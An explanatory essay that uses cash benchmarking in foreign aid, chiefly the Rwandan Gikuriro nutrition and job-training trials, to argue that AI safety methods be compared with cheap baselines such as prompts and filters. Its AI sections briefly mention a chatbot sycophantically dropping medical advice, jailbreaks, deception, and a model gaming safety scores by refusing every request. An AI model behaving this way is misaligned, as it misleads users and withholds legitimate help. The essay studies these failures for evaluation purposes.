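# Testing AI safety methods against cheap baselines: what cash comparisons in foreign aid can teach

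## Why compare with a cheap alternative instead of with nothing

Cash benchmarking compares an in-kind foreign aid programme, which delivers goods, training or services, with unconditional cash transfers that cost the donor the same amount. This test is harder to pass than a comparison with no aid, since a family that receives a cow is nearly always better off than a family that receives nothing. People who develop safety methods for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning techniques intended to make an AI model behave as intended or to detect when it does not, face a similar choice of test. They can compare a model that has the method with the same model without it, or they can compare the method with the simplest low-cost measure that might achieve the same thing.

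### What each kind of control can show

An untreated control is a group or model that receives no intervention, so comparing a method with it shows whether the method has any effect. An active comparator receives a different intervention, which lets researchers test whether the method does more than that alternative.

Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 600 of 1,000 test questions. A team spends some months on a new safety method, and the figure rises to 700. The team can truthfully report that the method works, since it beats doing nothing by 10 percentage points. Someone else then adds one sentence to the original chatbot's standing instructions, which costs nothing, and the figure rises from 600 to 720. With 1,000 questions, a gap of two points could easily be chance, so the cautious reading is that the method and the sentence work about equally well. The team's experiment could not have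 shown that a free change works about as well as the method, because it compared the method only with the unmodified chatbot.

Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI researchers did. The International Conference on Harmonisation, which brought together regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States, issued the guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000). It distinguishes between trials meant to show that a treatment has an effect and trials meant to show how it compares with another treatment. A placebo works well for the first purpose, but the guideline lists the lack of comparative information as a disadvantage of placebo-controlled trials.

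Researchers still have reason to keep the untreated group. If a new drug and an established one produce the same result, the trial alone may not show whether both worked or neither did. ICH therefore recommends using three groups in some situations: the new treatment, the established treatment and a placebo. The same holds for the chatbot when the method and the sentence both score 700. Both raised the score if the untouched model scores 600, but neither did if it also scores 700.

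The guideline also warns that a comparison can be unfair. A new drug will look better than it is if investigators give too low a dose of the established drug, or recruit patients for whom that drug has already failed. Similarly, an AI safety method will look better than it is if the alternative is a carelessly written instruction to the model.

Medical research usually compares a new treatment with the best current one, known as the standard of care, as the economists McIntosh and Zeitlin point out in *Cash versus Kind* (2023). But Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi Regional Clinical Trials Addressing Standard of Care Variability* (2025) describes cancer trials in which the standard differs between regions or changes during the trial. Drug developers also don't always compare against the standard of care. Applied Clinical Trials' *Study Examines Use of Optimal Control Groups in Randomized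 Clinical Trials* reports that 55 of the 65 pivotal trials behind 44 approved drugs for systemic rheumatic diseases had no group on an active treatment.

In an add-on trial, a common design in medicine, every patient receives the standard therapy, and half also receive the new drug while the other half receive a placebo. This design suits a drug that doctors would prescribe alongside the standard therapy. A safety method that a company would use together with a written instruction should be tested the same way, with the instruction alone in one group and the instruction plus the method in the other.

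### Cash as the index fund of aid

Aid has no obvious standard of care. McIntosh and Zeitlin suggest that the best-validated anti-poverty programme may be Targeting the Ultra-Poor, run by the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC. But it costs about $3,700 per household, involves a year of intensive work and serves only the very poorest, so it is an awkward benchmark for a $150 nutrition project.

*Show Them the Money* (Blattman and Niehaus, 2014) proposed comparing aid programs with giving poor families the same money in cash. The Indian nonprofit Bandhan spent $331 to get $166 worth of livestock and other assets to a poor family. In Rwanda, donating one pregnant cow through the charity Heifer International, with training and support, could cost as much as $3,000. For that sum, the charity could have given ten families $300 each, roughly half the country's income per person at the time. Blattman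 and Niehaus accepted that a cow helps a family, but asked whether it helps one family more than the money would help ten.

They called cash "the index funds of international development". An index fund holds a broad bundle of shares and pays nobody to pick them, so its costs are low and its return follows the market. Investors can compare a professional manager's return, after fees, with the fund's. A cash transfer similarly involves almost no active management, and what it achieves depends on what the recipients do with it. If an agency hires experts to choose, buy and deliver something else, the results should be better than if it had given recipients the same money as cash.

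Blattman and Niehaus give the example of a programme in northern Uganda that helped very poor women become traders. Each woman received a $150 grant, five days of training and planning help, and follow-up visits from aid workers, at a total cost of nearly $700. The visits raised profits, so evaluators who tested only whether they helped would have approved them. But the visits cost more than twice as much as the grant and achieved far less per dollar than the grant and training.

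Niehaus had an interest in the outcome, as co-founder and president of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. But there are practical reasons to use cash as a benchmark that don't depend on his word, and they hold even if cash is not the best form of aid. Cash is simple to deliver. The Center for Global Development's *More Results for the Money* (2018) calls it just about the lowest-cost way to help someone, so its effect per dollar can serve as a floor. Researchers can also choose any amount of cash to give, which they can't do with livestock, and McIntosh and Zeitlin relied on this in Rwanda to match the cost of the programmes they studied. Finally, a donor who pays for a programme could almost always have given the money away instead, so the comparison is with a real alternative.

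Blattman and Niehaus expected aid to outperform cash when the aid pays for public goods, which benefit people other than the buyer. A vaccine also protects the neighbours' children, but a parent with little money may reasonably spend it on something more urgent, even when the whole village would gain from the vaccination. McIntosh and Zeitlin add missing markets as another good reason for in-kind aid. They want the benchmark to make policymakers state such a reason openly before paying for a complicated programme with high overheads.

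A post on the World Bank blog *Let's Talk Development* raises a fair objection to the index-fund analogy: a programme should also be better than the next best alternative, which may not be cash, so beating cash is only a minimum. The post also says that cash has another advantage, because people's spending reveals what they value. This advantage has no counterpart in AI safety, where the cheap alternative acts on a model and doesn't show what the model's users would have chosen.

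The idea became policy within a few years. In 2018 USAID, then the US government's main aid agency, published the first of a series of evaluations that compared its own programmes with cash. According to the Center for Global Development, USAID was the first national donor agency to use such comparisons to plan its spending.

### Language models and the methods that make them safer

Most of these AI safety methods apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains how developers pre-train one. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between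 units to reduce the model's errors. These strengths, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as medical questions with good answers, so that its weights change and it behaves more like the examples. Developers call this safety fine-tuning when the purpose is to make the model less likely to cause harm. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question and any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Prompting can change what the model does without changing its weights.

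Activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce while turning a prompt into an answer. Unlike the model's weights, they change with each input. Researchers can read activations, for instance to look for signs of deception, or alter them while the model runs, which is called steering.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of steering. A medical chatbot tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital. The patient replies that it is probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees. Giving way like this to please the user is called sycophancy. To counter it, researchers write pairs of statements, one that stands by an honest assessment and one that abandons it under pressure. They feed both into the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and average the difference across all the pairs. Adding that average back into the layer while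 the chatbot writes its replies pushes it towards standing by its assessment. A company could instead write "do not change your medical advice merely because the patient disagrees" in the standing instructions, and test how well that works.

Safety methods target many failures besides sycophancy. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI systems devised safety methods for ten common failures, including deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse).

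Researchers measure progress on such failures with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *AdvBench* and *StrongReject*, for example, consist of harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) tested its models on 500 requests from *AdvBench* and 300 from *StrongReject*. A separate AI model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of unsafe answers.

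A model can improve such a score by refusing every request, since it then never gives an unsafe answer, but it also never helps anyone. To limit this loss of usefulness, Anthropic rejected any safety method that significantly lowered its models' results on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. A safety method can also affect other kinds of safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of 18 datasets, found that steering a model to improve one behaviour often changed others substantially, with social behaviours worsening by up to 76%.

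### What could play the part of cash

Three candidates stand out for the role of cheap baseline, the simplest low-cost intervention that could plausibly reach the same goal.

The cheapest alternative is a prompt. Barez and colleagues call prompting one of the simplest ways to control a model's behaviour, and report that it often outperforms methods that intervene on the model's internals. But models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and a prompt doesn't change the model itself, so an attacker who gets round the instruction is dealing with the same model as before.

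If a team proposes an elaborate new way of training a model, another possible baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on more examples of the desired behaviour. This takes more resources than a prompt, but a team that is already training a model has most of what it needs.

Filters can block harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. They range from lists of forbidden phrases to a second AI model. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This takes much more work, and whether it counts as a cheap alternative depends on what it replaces.

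None of the three baselines applies as widely as cash does in aid. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's prompt or filter, so neither is a real alternative to a method that has to work through the weights alone.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparator can matter. It introduces FATE, a method for training AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The model repairs its own failed attempts, an automatic checker selects the good repairs, and the model is trained on those. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 81.2% of attacks succeeded against the untreated model and 54.0% after FATE. The paper also reports results for two simpler alternatives. Training for longer only reduced the figure to 78.1%, so extra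 training time explains little of the gain. Training on the model's repairs without the checker reduced it to 62.1%. FATE's gain is therefore about 27 points over the untreated model, but about eight over the version without the checker. FATE also completed more of its assigned tasks than that version, 39.2% against 28.1%.

### The question for AI safety

Should a safety method have to beat the cheapest plausible alternative at equal cost, and do papers show whether it does?

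The argument for requiring this comparison is the one Blattman and Niehaus made about cows. Research time, computing power and a model's usefulness are all limited, and a method that does no better than a paragraph of instructions wastes them, even if it clearly beats an untreated model. One reasonable objection is that safeguards can work in layers, so a method that loses to a filter on its own may still catch what the filter misses. Another, from Barez and colleagues, is that prompts and filters give no insight into why a safeguard failed, which research on a model's internals might supply. Even in medicine, ICH accepts that a less effective treatment can be worth having if it is safer. These objections justify keeping some methods that lose, but the comparison is still needed, because a reader who does not know the size of the loss cannot judge whether the other benefits make up for it.

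Practice varies even among papers on similar methods. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a form of steering, includes among its comparators a prompt that reminds the model, before and after the user's question, to follow safety policies. It also gives every method that needs training the same safe and unsafe examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) retrained a rival method on its own set of prompts, because the rival had originally used far less data, and still found that its own method gave harmful answers 4.50% of the time on average, against 11.50% for the rival. *SafeSteer* (2025) lists the unsteered model and two other steering methods as baselines, but no written safety instruction.

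## How to design a comparison with cash of equal cost

Before a programme begins, a donor has to decide how much cash to give the comparison group, but the donor learns what the programme cost only once it is over. McIntosh and Zeitlin dealt with this problem in a trial of Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme in Rwanda. They gave different villages different amounts of cash, worked out the programme's actual cost afterwards, and estimated the effect that cash of exactly that cost would have had.

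USAID developed Gikuriro with Catholic Relief Services and a Dutch development organisation, SNV. Gikuriro's staff taught families about nutrition, cooking and hygiene, ran farmer field schools that handed out seeds and small livestock, and set up savings groups. GiveDirectly sent the cash to households by mobile phone.

McIntosh and Zeitlin, in *Lessons from a cash benchmarking evaluation*, set two conditions for a strict comparison. The cash must go to the same kind of people as the programme, and the donor must spend as much per person on the cash as on the programme. Most earlier trials of cash against food aid had instead matched the value of what people received. For a programme like Gikuriro, that value is much lower than the donor's spending. A household that took part in everything received training and goods worth about $70, of which about $5 was goods, while the donor spent about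 $142. A trial that gave the comparison households $70 in cash would have ignored about half of the donor's spending.

### Agree on who is eligible and what to measure

GiveDirectly often selects people by visible signs of poverty, such as the quality of their roof, while Gikuriro's staff consulted the community. If each had used its own method, they would have chosen different households, and nobody could have told whether a difference in results came from the aid or from the people who received it.

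The researchers and both organisations therefore agreed on criteria that anyone could check. A household was eligible if the government's growth monitoring had found a malnourished child there, or if it belonged to one of the two poorest official poverty classes and included a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. A survey firm listed every household in the study villages and gave both organisations the names of the eligible ones in the same way. The researchers randomly chose up to eight eligible households per village to survey and did not tell either organisation which ones, so neither could give them special attention. They also surveyed up to four ineligible households per village, because aid can affect the neighbours of those who receive it.

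This rule may put cash at a disadvantage. McIntosh and Zeitlin accept that cash might do better with other recipients, or in larger amounts, than a strict comparison allows. Their design shows only what Gikuriro's target group would have gained from receiving the program's budget as cash, not how much good cash can do in general.

The next step is to settle which outcomes to measure. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2017), in *Benchmarking USAID-Funded Health Programs against Household Grants*, registered five main outcomes: household consumption, dietary variety, anaemia, child growth, and household wealth other than land. The secondary outcomes included savings, debt, health knowledge, vaccination and housing quality.

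A comparison between a nutrition programme and cash should measure more than nutrition, because people spend cash on many different things. A small transfer may improve a dozen outcomes slightly and none of them by enough to detect. McIntosh and Zeitlin warn that a comparison on a single outcome will probably understate what cash does for people's welfare. But the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. McIntosh and Zeitlin guarded against this by naming their outcomes publicly and adjusting their significance tests for the number of outcomes.

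The researchers registered the trial late, on 31 October 2017, as the final survey was ending, although they state in the paper that they had not yet received the data. Anyone planning a similar trial would do better to register before handing anything out, so that readers don't have to take their word for this.

### Estimate the cost and choose the cash amounts

Before the trial began, the researchers estimated that Gikuriro would cost $119 per beneficiary household. They used the ingredients method, which means listing everything a programme uses and pricing each item.

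The researchers bracketed this figure because they did not trust it enough to build the trial on it alone. They chose three amounts of cash that would cost the donor $77, $119 and $152 per household, so that the estimate lay in the middle of the range. After GiveDirectly's expenses, households would receive $41.32, $83.63 and $116.91. The researchers also added a much larger transfer of $532, which GiveDirectly chose as the amount it expected to bring the most benefit per dollar.

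To keep the groups similar, the researchers then sorted 248 villages into 22 blocks by district and poverty, and a computer assigned the villages at random within each block. Gikuriro went to 74 villages, and another 74 were the untreated control group. The three small cash amounts went to 22 villages each, 66 in all, and the large amount went to the remaining 34.

The researchers assigned whole villages because Gikuriro works through village classes and groups, which a household next door could easily join. Village assignment also reduces the risk that one household's cash affects a neighbour in the control group. But it makes the trial less precise. Households in one village share weather, prices and local officials, so 165 households in 22 villages provide less information than 165 scattered across the country. The margins of error have to allow for this, and the researchers acknowledge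 that some of their tests on the cash amounts had limited statistical power, meaning a limited chance of detecting a real difference.

Designers also have to choose how to deliver the cash. In the Gikuriro comparison, most cash households received monthly payments for a year, while others received a lump sum or could choose between the two. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the monthly payments and with only the lump sums, and the results were broadly similar. To match Gikuriro's purpose, GiveDirectly also handed out a flyer on the importance of child nutrition, but households could spend the money as they liked.

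### Work out the cost again after delivery

After both programmes had run, the researchers recalculated their costs from actual spending. They took the donor's point of view and so included management, transport, offices and a share of each organisation's international headquarters. They left out the cost of finding eligible households, which was the same for everyone, and the cost of monitoring and evaluation. They also tried to count only the parts of Gikuriro whose benefits the trial could measure, which were those that some villages received and others did not.

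The difference in scale made costs hard to compare. Gikuriro spread its fixed costs over 56,127 households in eight districts, while GiveDirectly was running a small study with four different payments. The researchers therefore asked GiveDirectly what each payment would have cost per household in a programme as large as Gikuriro. That is fairer than using the study's own costs, but it compares a projection by one of the competing organisations with the recorded costs of a programme that ran at that size. If cash turned out to be more expensive to deliver than GiveDirectly projected, the trial would make cash look better than it is. A costing expert who worked neutrally for USAID and the researchers helped with both sets of figures.

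GiveDirectly's overheads take a larger share of the donor's money when payments are small. In the group that received the smallest payments, about 63% of the money reached the household, compared with 80% in the third group and 94% in the group that received the large transfer. So the cash benchmark is easier to beat for a cheap in-kind programme than for an expensive one.

Gikuriro's final cost was $141.84 per beneficiary household, 19% above the estimate. But this is still the wrong number for the comparison, because not every eligible household took part.

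The trial measures intention-to-treat effects, which are average effects on everyone offered an intervention, whether or not they took it up. Suppose 100 households are offered a programme, 80 join, and each of those 80 gains $10 a month. The average gain over all 100 is $8. Comparing that $8 with the cost of serving one participant would be unfair, because the average includes 20 households that were never served. The cost has to be averaged over the same 100 households.

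How much a donor saves when a household stays away depends on the activity. If a household doesn't join a savings group, the donor avoids the cost of serving it. A training class costs the same however many people come. The researchers judged that about 60% of Gikuriro's cost was avoidable in this way. The formula is:

**cost per eligible household = cost per beneficiary × (unavoidable share + avoidable share × take-up)**

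With take-up of 80%, Gikuriro's cost is $141.84 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80), or about $124.80. The paper's figure is $124.49, and the difference comes from rounding in the shares. GiveDirectly spends nothing on households it doesn't pay, so the cost of cash is the cost per beneficiary multiplied by take-up.

| Group | Villages | Cash received | Cost per beneficiary | Take-up | Cost per eligible household | Distance from Gikuriro's cost |
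|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated control | 74 | none | none | none | none | set to 0 |
| Gikuriro | 74 | none | $141.84 | 80% | $124.49 | 0 |
| Lower cash | 22 | $41.32 | $66.02 | 81% | $53.58 | −$70.91 |
| Middle cash | 22 | $83.63 | $111.09 | 86% | $95.86 | −$28.63 |
| Upper cash | 22 | $116.91 | $145.43 | 83% | $121.24 | −$3.25 |
| Large cash | 34 | $532 | $566.55 | 91% | $517.44 | +$392.95 |

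Take-up changes the order of the groups. The upper cash payment cost slightly more than Gikuriro per beneficiary, but slightly less per eligible household.

The 60% is a judgement. Gikuriro's cost per eligible household would have been about $113 if it could have avoided all of its costs for households that stayed away, and $142 if it could have avoided none.

In their companion trial of job training, *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) mention that researchers can instead estimate the effect on participants alone and compare it with the cost per participant, which is nearly always easier to calculate. This requires assuming that the offer had no effect on people who turned it down. That assumption would be hard to defend for Gikuriro, where a mother who skipped the cooking class could still learn from a neighbour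 who went.

### Why one guess would have missed

If the researchers had trusted their estimate of $119, they would have paid every cash household the middle amount. This would have cost $95.86 per eligible household, or 23% less than Gikuriro. A reader could not have told whether Gikuriro's advantage on some outcome came from its design or from the extra $29.

The estimate was wrong because Gikuriro cost more than planned, GiveDirectly cost less, take-up differed between the two, and non-participation reduced GiveDirectly's costs more than Gikuriro's. McIntosh and Zeitlin conclude that comparisons based on anticipated costs "will almost inevitably be wrong after the fact".

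Even the three small payments did not quite cover the programme's cost, since the highest was $3.25 below it. The gap was much larger in the job-training trial, where the programme was expected to cost $464.25 per person but finally cost $332.27, while the cheapest cash payment cost $394.93. The researchers had planned to estimate a value between their cash amounts but had to estimate one 16% below the lowest. McIntosh and Zeitlin advise using a wider range of cash amounts and allowing for uncertain take-up when choosing it.

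### Adjust the results to equal cost

No village received cash that cost exactly $124.49 per eligible household, so its effect has to be estimated from the amounts that villages did receive. McIntosh and Zeitlin do this with a regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers that best fit a given equation to the data. Without the labels for household, village and block, their equation is:

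**Y₂ = α + δᵀ·T + δᴳᴷ·Tᴳᴷ + γ·τ + β·X + ρ·Y₁ + ε**

The symbols have the following meanings.

- Y₂ is the outcome for one household, or one child, in the final survey.
- α is the starting level, which can differ from one block of villages to another.
- T is 1 if the village received either Gikuriro or cash, and 0 if it was in the control group.
- Tᴳᴷ is 1 if the village received Gikuriro, and 0 otherwise.
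- τ is the last column of the table above, in hundreds of dollars: the cost of the village's cash payment minus the cost of Gikuriro. It is 0 for Gikuriro and for the control group.
- X stands for characteristics of the household before the trial, and β for their influence on the outcome.
- Y₁ is the same outcome in the first survey, and ρ shows how strongly it predicts the final one. When the first survey did not measure an outcome, this term drops out.
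- ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

The remaining three coefficients, δᵀ, δᴳᴷ and γ, are the ones that matter for the comparison. If two households were alike at the start and only one received cash, the equation adds δᵀ + γ·τ for that household. It adds nothing for the other, which is in the control group, because T, Tᴳᴷ and τ are all 0 there. If the cash cost exactly as much as Gikuriro, τ would be 0 and only δᵀ would remain. So δᵀ is the estimated effect of cash at Gikuriro's cost, and γ is the estimated effect of each additional $100.

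The equation adds δᵀ + δᴳᴷ for a household in a Gikuriro village. Subtracting the effect of cash of equal cost leaves δᴳᴷ, the cost-equivalent difference. For an outcome where more is better, a positive δᴳᴷ favours Gikuriro and a negative one favours cash.

For example, researchers measured the variety of a household's diet by the number of food groups it ate from, which averaged 4.77 in the control group. They estimated δᵀ at 0.20, γ at 0.09 and δᴳᴷ at −0.01. Cash costing $124.49 would therefore have added 0.20 food groups, while Gikuriro added 0.19. The margin of error was about a quarter of a food group in either direction, so the trial rules out a large difference but not a small one.

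The disputed 60% makes little difference to the result for diet. If none of Gikuriro's costs were avoidable, the benchmark would rise by about $17, and the estimated effect of cash would rise by 0.09 × 0.17, or less than 0.02 food groups.

By chance, children in the villages that received the large transfer were about 0.2 standard deviations taller and heavier for their age before any money arrived. Without the first-survey term, Y₁, in the equation, some of that difference would have looked like an effect of the cash.

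### What the straight line assumes

Using the term γ·τ means assuming that each additional $100 has the same effect, so the results for cash lie on a straight line. Using that line to estimate the effect at an untested cost is called linear interpolation if the cost is between the amounts tested, and extrapolation if it is outside their range.

The line uses data from all 100 cash villages, so its estimates are less erratic than separate estimates for each amount. In separate estimates, payments of $41, $84 and $117 changed the diet score by +0.40, −0.25 and +0.36 food groups. A payment of $84 is unlikely to harm a family's diet when a smaller and a larger payment both improve it, and the drop could be due to chance. The line puts all three effects between about 0.14 and 0.20.

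A curve could fit the data more closely than a straight line, but it would also fit more of the noise. The researchers tried a quadratic, which can bend once, and a cubic, which can bend twice and pass through all four cash results exactly. For household consumption, the standard error of the cost-equivalent difference, a measure of its uncertainty, was 0.079 with the straight line, 0.102 with the quadratic and 0.127 with the cubic. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so matching the straight line's precision would require a sample about 67% larger with the quadratic and 158% larger with the cubic.

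This gain depends on the line being roughly right. Over a short distance it usually will be, and the upper cash payment was only $3.25 away from Gikuriro's cost. The large payment is more of a worry because it was nearly $400 away, with nothing in between, and one distant point can tilt a line. But including it made the estimate for consumption more precise without changing it much. When the researchers left it out, the estimate moved from −0.193 to −0.185 and its standard error rose from 0.079 to 0.103.

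McIntosh and Zeitlin repeated the exercise, leaving out each of the other cash payments in turn. With the straight line and the two curves, this gave seven versions of every comparison. Cash did better on consumption in all seven. For diet, the estimates ranged from 0.28 food groups in favour of cash to 0.14 in favour of Gikuriro. They call their results highly robust, which is fair for the outcomes where they found a significant difference. But the tie on diet is less certain than the −0.01 estimate suggests, because it depends partly on the choice of a straight line.

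They had also committed to the straight line before the analysis, so they could not try several shapes and report whichever suited them. But they concede that three small amounts close together and one large one are a poor test of whether the true relationship is straight. The job-training trial used more amounts in the middle of the range, and some of the benefits in that trial peaked at a little over $400.

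The adjustment makes the estimate less precise than a direct comparison between two groups, but the direct comparison would be between programmes of different cost. In the job-training trial, where the adjustment required extrapolating beyond the data, McIntosh and Zeitlin report standard errors 12% to 40% larger on the main outcomes. A researcher would need a sample 25% to 96% larger to make up for that.

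### Equal cost and benefit per dollar

Many evaluations compare programmes by their cost-effectiveness ratio, which is benefit divided by cost, instead of trying to equalise costs. This makes it possible to compare programmes of very different sizes. It can also rank them differently than their effects alone would, as the results for diet show. For these results, McIntosh and Zeitlin treat the three small cash payments as one group.

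| Group | Effect on diet (food groups) | Cost per eligible household | Effect per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash | 0.55 | $517.44 | 0.106 |
| Gikuriro | 0.19 | $124.49 | 0.155 |
| Small cash | 0.17 | $90.28 | 0.186 |

The large transfer had the biggest effect per household but the smallest effect per dollar, and the three groups rank in opposite order in the two columns. At equal cost, Gikuriro and cash had equal effects.

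With $100,000, a donor can give about 193 households the large transfer, serve about 803 with Gikuriro, or give about 1,108 a small transfer. The gains across all households add up to about 106 food groups with the large transfer, 155 with Gikuriro and 186 with small transfers. A donor who cares only about the total should choose the small transfers, but one who wants to improve each family's diet substantially might well prefer the large transfer, even though it would reach fewer than a fifth as many households.

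To act on a cost-effectiveness ratio, a donor must therefore be willing to change either the number of people served or the size of the budget. The donor must also assume that benefits keep growing in proportion to spending, which trials rarely test. A programme with high fixed costs may not work at all on half the money. The trial also had no expensive version of Gikuriro, so we don't know what the programme would have achieved with $517 per household. Such a version is plausible, since a related programme in neighbouring Burundi cost between $676 and $766 per beneficiary. For this reason, McIntosh and Zeitlin do not treat the comparison between Gikuriro and the large transfer as strict benchmarking.

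A comparison at equal cost avoids most of these assumptions. When two programmes cost the same per household, the one with the larger effect is also more cost-effective. The comparison still relies on the assumption about the line, but only for the gap between the programme's cost and the nearest cash amounts.

The regression can test whether the benefits of cash are proportional to spending. They are proportional only if the straight line, extended down to zero cost, meets the control group's result, which requires δᵀ to equal γ multiplied by Gikuriro's cost in hundreds of dollars. For diet, the product is 0.09 × 1.24, or about 0.11, while δᵀ was 0.20. These estimates suggest that the first $124 improved diet more per dollar than later money did. But the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers could not rule out proportional benefits for any of their main outcomes.

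Ratios are also hard to estimate precisely for cheap programmes, because dividing by a small cost magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. The standard error on the effect per $100 was 0.162 for the small transfers and 0.024 for the large one, so the reversed order in the table could easily be due to chance. With about 1,800 eligible households, the researchers could show a difference in benefit per dollar between Gikuriro and cash for only one main outcome, consumption. They advise caution about attempting such comparisons when budgets are small and expected effects are modest.

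## What the comparisons with cash found about in-kind aid

In one of the two trials in Rwanda, neither Gikuriro, the nutrition programme, nor cash of the same cost measurably improved children's growth, diets or anaemia within about a year. In the other, the job-training programme clearly beat an untreated control group, but cash of the same cost did better than the programme on several of the outcomes that matter most to poor young people, including income. A donor who compared the programme only with the control group would have called it a success.

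### Gikuriro and cash of the same cost

Thirteen months after the first survey, McIntosh and Zeitlin found no significant difference between Gikuriro villages and the control group on any of the five main outcomes. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out increases of more than 9% in consumption and more than 0.13 standard deviations in children's height for their age. The standard deviation here is based on how much height varies among healthy children of the same age. Families in Gikuriro villages did no better on health knowledge or sanitation, although the programme taught both.

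Their savings, however, roughly doubled. The savings groups took only 6% of Gikuriro's budget, while the farmer field schools took 41%.

The three small cash payments did not significantly change the main outcomes either. But families who received them cut their debts by 77%, and the value of their productive assets (the things they use to earn a living) rose by 26%.

After adjusting for cost, McIntosh and Zeitlin estimated that consumption was about 19% lower with Gikuriro than with cash. Gikuriro families also had more debt and fewer assets, but more savings. The researchers found no significant difference in diet, anaemia or child growth.

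The researchers estimate that a family given Gikuriro instead of cash of the same cost consumes $28.32 less per month, owes $8.35 more and has $18.70 more in savings. The extra savings are probably worth less than they look, because Gikuriro's savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while borrowers paid an average of 22% to microfinance lenders and sometimes over 60% to informal ones. About a third of families had both savings and debts at the start, and for them, paying off the debt first usually makes sense.

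The consumption figure is harder to take literally. A cash grant that cost as much as Gikuriro would have given a family about $10 a month over the year, so spending the money could not by itself have raised consumption by $28 a month. Returns on investments or lower spending in Gikuriro villages might explain some of the gap. Chance could also have enlarged it, since the margin of error runs from about 4% to about 35%. Neither Gikuriro nor the small payments changed consumption significantly compared with the control group. The trial gives good evidence that cash did better on consumption, but much weaker evidence about the size of the difference.

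Gikuriro may also have had too little time to show benefits. Families had been receiving cash for about 12 months when the final survey began, but Gikuriro had been working with households for only eight or nine. McIntosh and Zeitlin point out that both organisations had six months' notice, so the delay probably reflects how long a complicated programme takes to start. They also cite a similar programme in Kenya, where most of the gains in child growth appeared within the first year. But nobody can check whether Gikuriro's benefits appeared later, because local governments wanted the programme everywhere and the control villages received it after a year.

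A low budget is another possible explanation. The related programme in Burundi, which cost about five times as much, did improve diets and reduce anaemia among new mothers. McIntosh and Zeitlin conclude that both approaches need more than $140 per household to meaningfully reduce child malnutrition within a year. An agency with less to spend might do better to give children vitamins and minerals directly.

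### What the large payment changed

The families who received $532 did much better. Their consumption and wealth rose, the value of their productive assets increased by 80%, and they ate a more varied diet, with more fish, fruit and oils. Their children also grew slightly better. Height for age improved by 0.09 standard deviations and weight for age by 0.07, and the share of children who were stunted (very short for their age) fell by six percentage points from about 50%. The evidence for these gains in growth is weaker than the evidence for consumption, since some would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

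McIntosh and Zeitlin also report a fall in child deaths. In the control group, 13 of 2,596 children died, compared with 2 of 1,200 in the large-payment group. At the control group's rate, about six of those 1,200 children would have died. The result is encouraging, but a difference of about four deaths is too small to show how many lives such a payment would save elsewhere.

They then calculated how much a donor would have to spend on cash to match Gikuriro on individual outcomes. Matching its effect on savings would take $694 per household, more than five times what Gikuriro cost, and matching its effect on height for age would take $277. Both figures depend on the straight-line assumption, and $694 is well above the largest payment in the trial. Even so, the estimates show that the choice between Gikuriro and cash depends heavily on the outcome. A donor who mainly wanted families to save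 would find Gikuriro cheap, but one who cared about consumption would not choose it at any of these prices.

### Job training against cash

The second trial compared cash with Huguka Dukore, a USAID programme whose name means "Get Trained and Let's Work". Trainees began with ten weeks of full-day classes on work habits, communication and money. Most then took a course on starting a business, nearly half completed training in a trade, and 39% became apprentices, mostly in tailoring or hairdressing.

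In *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) followed 1,848 poor and underemployed young people who had signed up for the training. Public lotteries assigned 485 of them to training, 672 to one of four cash payments, 203 to both training and cash, and 488 to a control group.

Eighteen months after the first survey, the training had produced benefits. Trainees worked about three hours more per week than the control group, which worked 18.4 hours. They also owned more productive assets, saved more, were more satisfied with their lives and scored half a standard deviation higher on a test of business knowledge based on the course.

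The cash recipients did better still. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Cash—Beyond COVID—Gains Strength* (2020) reports the changes relative to the control group, based on an earlier version of the results.

| Outcome | Training | $317 cash | $410 cash | $503 cash | $750 cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive assets | +154% | +394% | +380% | +384% | +402% |
| Hours worked | +16% | not significant | +35% | not significant | not significant |
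| Employment rate | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Monthly income | not significant | +76% | +108% | +114% | +73% |
| Household consumption per person | not significant | +20% | +27% | +23% | +36% |

The percentages for assets are only a rough guide, since about a third of participants owned no productive assets at the 18-month survey, and a percentage change means little for someone starting from zero. No group's employment rate rose significantly, because people who already had work took on most of the extra hours.

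These results compare each option with no programme. The training ended up costing only about $332 per person, less than any cash payment in the table, so the researchers had to extend the line through the cash results below the lowest-cost payment.

On this estimate, cash of equal cost did significantly better than training on five measures: monthly income, productive assets, livestock, the young person's own consumption and satisfaction with life. Training did significantly better only on business knowledge. That advantage is limited, because the course had taught the material on the test, and the extra knowledge did not lead trainees to start more businesses than cash recipients did.

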